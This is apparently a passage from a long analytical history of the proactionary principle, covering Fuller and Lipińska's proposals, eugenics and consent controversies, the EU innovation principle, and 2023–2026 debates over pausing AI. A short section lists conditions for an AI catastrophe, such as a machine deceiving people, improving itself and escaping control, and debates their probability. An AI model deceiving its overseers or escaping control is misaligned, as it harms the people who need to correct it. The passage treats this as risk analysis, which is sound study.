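In 2012 Fuller wrote that supporters of the proactionary principle would rebuild the welfare state to encourage "securitized risk taking", by which he seems to have meant taking risks that the state would underwrite. Multiverse Minutiae's *Proactionaries vs. Precautionaries* (2021) reproduces the passage. In 2014 Fuller offered the idea to social democrats in a handbook from a think tank headed by Peter Mandelson, an architect of New Labour in Britain.

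Fuller blamed the philosopher John Rawls for the welfare state's poor image. Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose if they did not know their place in it, and thought they would make sure the worst place was tolerable. Fuller objected that this bases the choice on fear and limits how well anyone can do. He wanted governments to spread the entrepreneur's attitude through the whole population. They would encourage risk-taking, publish the results and compensate the people harmed.

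Fuller expected later generations to get used to the results. In his example, critics were right that replacing horses with cars would make the air dirtier and cause people to lose touch with nature. But catalytic converters and pollution laws dealt with the worst of the pollution, and people came to value speed and convenience more than anything a horse could offer. Fuller did not mention road accidents, which kill about 1.2 million people a year according to the World Health Organization. The example shows that people can adapt to a loss, but not that the loss was worthwhile, since they can adapt to bad changes too.

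Fuller was also unclear about how much protection people would get. Holbrook and Briggle read his earlier work as saying that the state would reward risk-takers and protect everyone else from the consequences. In the 2014 essay, Fuller wrote that proactionaries want a world in which people "are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions" but get recognition for having done their best. Perhaps he meant that volunteers would give up their protection while bystanders kept theirs. But he also asked people to treat everything they value as negotiable, including their own lives, and people who die can't be compensated. He suggested rewards that would keep a risk-taker's "spirit alive", which sounds more like commemoration than material support.

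### Who would own a gene?

Fuller and Lipińska feared that companies would come to own valuable genes taken from people. They proposed "hedgenetics", which would give ownership to the people who carry the genes. As Scalambrino describes it, the law would first recognise genes as patentable property. Groups who shared a gene would then hold the rights collectively and have a duty to look after it. The name comes from hedge funds, because ownership would protect people against changes in the value of their genetic information.

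Suppose a rare genetic variant protects the families of one valley against heart disease. A drug company that wanted to use it would have to pay the families, who could bargain as a group. That seems fairer than letting the company keep all the profit.

But Scalambrino noticed that the scheme needs two steps, and that a government might take only the first. Genes would then become property, and companies might end up owning them after all. David and Meredith found it paradoxical to create intellectual property to keep genes out of private hands. In 2013, the year before the book appeared, the US Supreme Court had chosen a simpler remedy, ruling that nobody can patent a natural gene merely by isolating it. Most traits would also be hard to own. *Utopia or Dystopia* cites Ramez Naam, a writer who favours human enhancement, as saying that thousands of genes contribute to intelligence or personality.

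In *Proactionary Biology*, a chapter of the same book on recovering the science of eugenics, Fuller and Lipińska (2014) suggested that people could return to "paths not taken" in history. They meant the progressive eugenics of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when many reformers in Britain and America hoped to build a better population along with a better state. They admitted that their own proposal was eugenics, but distinguished it both from the old kind, in which the state decided who should have children, and from a free market in which parents would design their babies.

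Many progressives supported the eugenic laws under which American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Scalambrino defended Fuller and Lipińska by arguing that some form of eugenics may be inevitable and that, if so, people should look for the best form. Cascio had criticised the same kind of argument among believers in the singularity. The blog review complained that Fuller and Lipińska wrote almost nothing about how to protect children, even though eugenics has mostly been about reproduction.

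### How far had Fuller moved from More?

More's principle protects individuals who want to try something new and leaves others free to stay out. Fuller made self-improvement a project for the whole species. According to Utopia or Dystopia, he and Lipińska thought that morphological freedom, the freedom to alter one's own body, could not mobilise people as earlier periods of great change had done. An extropian would find this alarming, because members of a movement that mobilises everyone have little patience with people who refuse to take part.

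More also tried to write a procedure, and by 2008 he had ten rules about forecasts, alternatives and reviews. Fuller was more interested in world-views and hoped that precautionary and proactionary people would organise into parties. He kept one part of More's procedure, the burden of proof. In the Breakthrough Institute interview he described precaution as a "side constraint", which people could impose in a particular case if they proved the need for it. Fuller would be less help to a regulator than More, because he explained which side should win when evidence was missing but said hardly anything about how to collect it.

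Max More relied on companies, courts and private codes, while Fuller looked to the state. Fuller praised the American governments of the Progressive era, the New Deal and the Great Society for experimenting on a national scale. His reliance on the state answers Goertzel's old complaint that extropians had no plan for sharing the benefits. A review quoted by Fuller and Lipińska's publisher praised the pair for addressing issues of social justice that libertarian transhumanists might overlook. But a state able to experiment on its whole population is close to what extropians most feared.

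On compensation they agreed more than their politics would suggest, although More expected whoever caused the harm to pay.

### Can any such principle guide policy?

J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle, philosophers at the University of North Texas, doubted that either the precautionary or the proactionary principle could determine what a government should do. They offered a cynical account and a hopeful one.

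On the cynical account, people use the principles to disguise decisions they have already made. Fuller had written that precautionary policymakers try to prevent the worst outcome. For an environmentalist, the worst outcome of fracking is polluted water, while for an investor it is a poor return. Both could cite the precautionary principle, one to oppose the wells and the other to support them. On the hopeful account, the principles help people start talking about their values. Holbrook and Briggle thought Fuller's outrageous tone might be meant to start that conversation, because he believed that overstatement invites others to join in.

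Holbrook and Briggle also thought the precautionary and proactionary principles differed only in degree. Nobody wants to release completely unknown chemicals or shut down all industry, so the question is how much people should know before they act. Max More had urged society to let a thousand flowers bloom and weed out the infected ones. In their version of the metaphor, a precautionary person inspects the seeds before sowing them.

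They proposed asking who has the "burden of risk" instead of who has the burden of proof. For each technology, everyone concerned would discuss who should pay for research into the dangers, who would suffer which harms, and who would have to put them right. This is a useful change. With the malaria mosquitoes, for example, it would direct attention to the villagers, who would bear most of the risk but did not make the technology.

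Fuller replied that principles need not work like formulas. A judge weighs one against another, and what matters is which takes priority. In a dispute over fracking, the judge could presume that it is bad until the drillers show that the damage would be small, or that it is good until opponents show that damage is likely. Fuller agreed that this choice was partly about the burden of proof, but thought it also depended on where society was supposed to be going. Lipińska was less generous, calling the precautionary principle a "cookie-cutter" that leaves no room for judgement. That is a poor description of the European Commission's version, which allows officials to decide to do nothing.

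Holbrook answered that Fuller had changed the subject from policy to politics. He said American parties fight bitterly over ideology but then govern in much the same direction.

Each side was partly right. The principles do leave a great deal open, as the gene drive case shows. But Holbrook and Briggle needed a default, because the company is either drilling or waiting while people discuss who should pay for the studies. *Knowledge kills action*, a later version of their essay, still gave principles a limited role in policy.

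### Who would get hurt?

The American bioethicist Carl Elliott was much harsher about Fuller and Lipińska's book in his review, *A Manifesto for Playing God with Human Evolution* (Elliott, 2014). An extract on the Genetic Literacy Project website shows he was troubled that they expected their programme to need "mass surveillance and experimentation" and accepted that many people might turn out to have been "used or sacrificed for science".

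Elliott thought they showed little awareness of how this would sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities. He mentioned the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left about 400 black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe its course. Modern research rules exist because of such abuses. Elliott thought the important question was who would be expected to take the risks.

Fuller saw those rules differently. In his *Guardian* essay he argued that today's review boards would object to much of the path-breaking research done on humans and other mammals before about 1980, and might forbid it. He may be right about some of it. But to show that the rules do more harm than good, he would also need to count the abuses they have prevented, and some abusive research, such as the Tuskegee study, taught doctors very little.

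Fuller also treated consent rather casually. In 2014 it emerged that Facebook had altered the news feeds of about 700,000 users, without giving them the chance to refuse, to see how this affected their emotions. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the problem was mainly rhetorical, and guessed that most users would welcome such research if the company promised to share the findings with them. David and Meredith raised the related worry that Fuller and Lipińska wanted everybody to help steer research by investing money or their own biology, even though some people know far more than others about what they would be agreeing to.

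The authors proposed honouring people harmed in experiments much as countries honour soldiers. Utopia or Dystopia replied that citizens might become "a very sophisticated form of lab rat", and that nobody had shown that looser rules speed up medical progress.

The philosopher Robert Frodeman returned to the subject in 2020 in *Blank and Pitiless*, his review of Fuller's later book *Nietzschean Meditations* for Issues in Science and Technology. He doubted that the workers who suffered in the mills of the industrial revolution would have agreed to be martyrs for the comfort of later generations. He also complained that Fuller ignored the danger of enhanced people dominating the rest. Fuller had acknowledged this problem in his interview with the Breakthrough Institute, where he called the fate of people who wish to remain "unenhanced" a bigger threat than unemployment, but he did not say what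 would protect them.

Fuller generally answered the charge of recklessness by arguing that standing still is also dangerous, because a species that fails to change in a changing world may die out. He wanted proactionaries to stop playing down the risks and to say more about what would count as adequate compensation. That is more candid than much transhumanist writing. But he and Lipińska had also compared the psychology of progress to a pyramid scheme, in which each person's success depends on recruiting others. Such schemes are notorious for leaving the losses with people who joined late and knew least.

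### The day after doomsday

Synthetic Zero's *Politics as Zombie Warfare* (2015) reports that Fuller described the politics of transhumanism as a conflict between people who look crazy and people who look like zombies. In a 2016 essay on the website of IEET, the institute Bostrom and Hughes had founded, he criticised some of his fellow transhumanists, arguing that concern with existential risk had given precaution "a new lease on life" as a general world-view. People had previously applied precaution to health and the environment, but now some were wondering whether to stop research on artificial intelligence altogether. Fuller acknowledged that Bostrom did not want this.

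He was right that fear of extinction can lead people to restrict a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous. But he compared the reasoning to Pascal's Wager, as More had done with Joy's, and described existential disasters as very unlikely. Bostrom's estimate of at least 25 per cent may be far too high, but an argument based on it does not rely on a tiny probability.

Fuller's main objection was that people are not powerful enough to annihilate humanity and are able to recover from their mistakes. He preferred the approach of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who asked how survivors would rebuild after a war that killed a quarter or a half of the world's population. Under this approach, governments should develop the technologies that people would need the day after such a disaster, since everyone would still have them if it never came.

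Fuller borrowed a distinction from archaeologists who study ancient hunting weapons. A reliable weapon is strong enough for every stress its maker expects, while a maintainable one is easy to repair after an unexpected failure. He wanted societies to be more like maintainable weapons. He also suggested that survivors could rebuild quickly, because countries that industrialised late had learned from those that went first.

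Much of this is sensible advice for pandemics and wars, but Fuller's historical example is less well supported. He wrote that the internet was developed so that communications would survive a nuclear attack. Engineers at Kahn's institute, the RAND Corporation, did study such networks, but the managers of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, said they had built it so that researchers could share computers.

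Kahn's method also requires survivors, but the dispute about existential risk concerns disasters that might kill everyone. Frodeman made this objection with the old example of gray goo, and thought Fuller had not taken it seriously. Fuller's essay does answer it, but only with a one-sentence assertion that people cannot build anything so destructive. The extropians could not have given that answer, because they shared Joy's forecasts.

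## Has the principle influenced policy or later movements?

Fuller gave the proactionary principle an academic audience, but More had written it for decision-makers. A few policy writers have cited it, but no law or public agency appears to have adopted it since 2004, and there is no good evidence that it changed an official decision. Others have promoted similar ideas with far more success, but the similarity is poor evidence that More influenced them, because many people who favour free markets had reached similar conclusions before him.

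The principle also lost its natural sponsor early, when Extropy Institute closed in 2006. After that, its spread depended on More and his readers.

### Economists and bloggers

In February 2007, a blogger at the economics website Econlib recommended More's essay for its "deep appreciation" of opportunity cost. The blogger argued that when people don't allow change, the progress they never see is as much a loss as the losses they do see. A reader replied that More's ranking of immediate threats above distant ones needed the qualifier "other things being equal" and could be dangerously misleading without it.

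In an August 2013 blog post, *Proactionary principle*, the climate scientist Judith Curry applied the idea to global warming. She disliked precaution as a guide to such complex problems and preferred making societies more resilient and adjusting policy as knowledge improved. She also quoted Fuller's joke that if a model predicts the end of the world in 50 years, the model will be gone in 25. A model's short life is a reason to distrust its forecast, but its replacement might predict something worse.

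More's principle fits climate policy awkwardly because he wrote it for new technologies, and coal is an old one. It would put the burden of proof on people who want to limit emissions, but they already have decades of evidence. One of Curry's readers thought the principle looked like "Business as Usual" for any well-managed organisation. Curry admired the principle but was not following More's revisions, since her list of sub-principles matches his version of July 2005.

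### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has had more success with a similar idea. *Permissionless Innovation*, his book published by the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that if innovators need officials' approval before they launch anything, people will get fewer and worse services at higher prices. Thierer proposes that the law should generally allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default. According to the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he has also worked for the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and R Street.

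The phrase "permissionless innovation" came from the internet's engineers, who meant that anyone could put a new service online without asking the network's owners. *Permissionless Innovation*, a critical essay from Hebrew University, cites a 2012 newspaper article in which Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, credited the practice with much of the internet's economic success. Thierer turned the idea into a rule for governments, drawing also on Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 and Virginia Postrel's 1998 defenses of trial and error. He could have developed that rule from these sources without More's work.

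Thierer eventually adopted More's term. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), a draft section of a longer study, he called the proactionary principle the better general default for AI policy, cited More's 2008 text and described permissionless innovation as another name for the same idea. This is probably the clearest endorsement by someone who writes for policymakers, but he was giving a new name to a view he already held.

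The two rules also differ on catastrophes. Thierer would allow the most extreme controls when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life". Because he wrote "or", a catastrophic harm might qualify even if it were unlikely, whereas More required both significant probability and severity. Thierer accepted precaution as the right default for autonomous weapons and thought the world must limit some uses of nuclear and chemical technology. But he also wanted critics of AI to prove their case by risk analysis, which would be hard for an unprecedented danger.

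In a white paper described in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir argued that hostility to precaution was taking hold among senior AI policymakers in the United States and Britain. They complained that opponents of precaution made it sound like Luddism. If they are right, this hostility has reached governments, but that does not show that More's principle caused it.

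### The innovation principle in Brussels

European companies did get a rule into official procedure. In October 2013 the chief executives of twelve of them wrote to the presidents of the main EU institutions to propose an "innovation principle". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Looking for real transparency* (2013) quotes their complaint about "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle and the avoidance of technological risk". Fondazione Giannino Bassetti's *The Innovation Principle* (2013) reproduces the proposed wording, which required lawmakers to take full account of the effect on innovation "whenever precautionary legislation is under consideration".

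The twelve companies included the chemical manufacturer BASF and together spent €21 billion a year on research, according to the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014). Members of the European Risk Forum, which called itself a think tank, had devised the innovation principle. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018), a hostile but detailed history, describes the forum as a lobby for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel companies. The forum's chairman replied that the tobacco companies had played no part in launching or promoting the principle. Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless found British American Tobacco listed at a 2017 meeting about it with Commission officials.

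In June 2015 three business groups published a joint position on the principle, and the EU's research commissioner endorsed it the same day. National ministers included the principle in their conclusions in May 2016, with a footnote recalling the precautionary principle. By July 2017 the Commission had added a research and innovation tool to its guidance for officials who prepare legislation.

Backers of the innovation principle had meanwhile widened it. Encompass' *The Innovation Principle* quotes a version that applies "whenever legislation is under consideration", so a company can invoke it against any proposed law. But it remains weaker than More's principle because it doesn't assign the burden of proof, so an official can study the effect on innovation and still ban the product.

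The innovation principle overlaps with More's demand that regulators count the benefits they would lose, but so did the Commission's own guidance of 2000. The principle's backers credited the European Risk Forum, and nothing in their campaign's history links it to More. Thierer listed the innovation principle as another name for More's principle, but he was quoting an American think tank's version, under which government should encourage innovation because most of it is beneficial and carries little risk. The EU's rule does not include that presumption.

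Trade unions warned that the innovation principle could be a "torpedo" against regulation before any democratic debate. Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, defended precaution as a way to steer innovation and said the question was "which way?" rather than yes or no. More had asked almost the same question in his July 2005 lecture, though he wanted a different default. In March 2019 campaigners were still trying to remove the principle from the rules for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, calling it incompatible with precaution in *Last chance to safeguard citizens protections by removing Innovation Principle* (2019).

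The innovation principle's effect on legislation looks modest. Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026) examined 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission. Only 40, or 18 per cent, explicitly assessed the effects on research and innovation, whereas the Commission's review board had reported 35 per cent for 2017–18. Some of the 219 concerned laws with little bearing on innovation, so not all of them needed to assess these effects. But Renda and his colleagues also found that the principle lacked a clear legal basis and an agreed definition, and that many officials did not know enough about it.

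Its most tangible results are small. The European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* lists two completed "innovation deals", in which officials and innovators examined whether existing rules hindered innovation. One concerned reusing electric car batteries and the other treating waste water.

### More against the AI pause

The extropians' arguments came up again in 2023 in a dispute over artificial intelligence. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories thought that such systems needed careful planning but that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". A week later, Yudkowsky argued in TIME that six months was far too short. He expected a conflict with a superhuman machine to end in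 "a total loss" and said nobody knew how to build one that cared about people.

More replied in the essay "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". Cannon (2023) summarises it in *AI Apocalypse* and quotes More calling the moratorium "a terrible idea". Part of More's case repeated his answer to Joy. He argued that China and Russia would probably not comply, and that a pause would delay advances in medicine and longevity. He added that people had predicted global disasters for centuries and had always been wrong. That record is a good reason to ask for evidence but a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

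He also warned of a "hardware overhang". Chips would keep getting better and more plentiful during a pause, so developers might make a larger and more dangerous leap when it ended. This is a serious objection to a pause that covers only training, but it is weaker if governments also restrict chips or if laboratories use the time well. The letter's signatories wanted laboratories to write common safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

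Max More also suggested that companies keep some of their research confidential so that bad actors could not catch up too quickly. This suggestion partly fills a gap in his reply to Joy, though it conflicts with the transparency he also wanted from the industry.

Max More accepted some restraint. He opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. This resembles the voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment he had allowed in 2000, but it is a large concession because the leading laboratories were trying to build general AI.

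### Should the risks be multiplied or added?

More wrote a second essay that year, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". In it he discussed a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, among them that the machine could act in the world, deceive people, improve itself and escape control. If a disaster needs all eight, one can multiply their probabilities. Eight independent conditions with an even chance each give

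(1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4%.

The British futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that there were many routes to catastrophe, so the risks should be added. Five independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each give a total risk of almost 10 per cent. The eight conditions are also not independent. A machine that can deceive people and improve itself is probably harder to control, so multiplying the conditions' probabilities gives too low a result.

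More conceded much of this in a comment on Wood's post. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying, and that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. But he thought a list of obstacles was still mostly the right way to assess the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

In the same comment he applied the proactionary principle to AI by name. He wrote that it "begins with a presumption favoring freedom to innovate" but also helps people choose a reasonable level of caution and the institutions to provide it. He wanted to rely on liability, product recalls and insurance, and feared that the industry would capture any central AI department. He cited American nuclear regulation as an example of the harm such agencies do. He pointed out that his own measures would slow AI compared with doing nothing.

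Like Taleb, Wood wanted regulators to treat global "ruin" differently from local harm. Max More said that this needed a longer discussion, but his reliance on liability still leaves global ruin uncovered.

### Andreessen's enemy

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He listed the precautionary principle as one name for a "mass demoralization campaign" and wrote, "Our enemy is the Precautionary Principle." He also called it a form of murder when people die because someone stopped the AI that could have saved them. Bradbury had told the extropians much the same thing in 2001.

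Andreessen's manifesto does not use the word "proactionary". Its list of "patron saints" includes Kurzweil, Postrel and Kevin Kelly, who had written his own version of More's principle, so extropian ideas may have reached Andreessen indirectly. The list also includes the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants faster technological progress, especially in AI. But Andreessen left out More's procedures for forecasting and for planning against side effects, and he listed "risk management" as one of the names for the campaign he opposed.

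### The old list meets again

In January 2026 More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated AI at an online event organised by Humanity+, the renamed World Transhumanist Association. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by an open supporter of rapid AI development, compares the event to a revival of the 1990s email list. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, has a section headed "The Proactionary Pushback". That heading is the closest thing to a recent use of the principle by name in the dispute over slowing AI, although More may not have used the word himself.

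More argued that the risk of building advanced AI had to be weighed against the risk of not building it, since everyone alive was dying of old age. Bostrom tried to quantify the same trade-off that year. More also thought that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to freedom.

In response, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty in which the United States and China would agree that nobody may build superintelligence. If North Korea broke the ban, they would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. He would call the outcome a success if humanity survived, even after a conventional war. His proposal requires less control over ordinary people than More feared, if dangerous AI needs large data centres. Sandberg thought treaties had more force than people assume, but he warned that AI was becoming smaller and more efficient,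 and therefore harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

More also asked why several AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all turn against people. Yudkowsky said that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people the same way as a machine with a single goal. His argument counters the hope that a complex machine will be kinder, but it doesn't address whether rival machines might restrain one another.

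Yudkowsky was only partly right in thinking that the four of them disagreed about predictions and not about values. He and More also disagree about what people should do while nobody can show whose prediction is right, and people may have to make that choice before better forecasts arrive.
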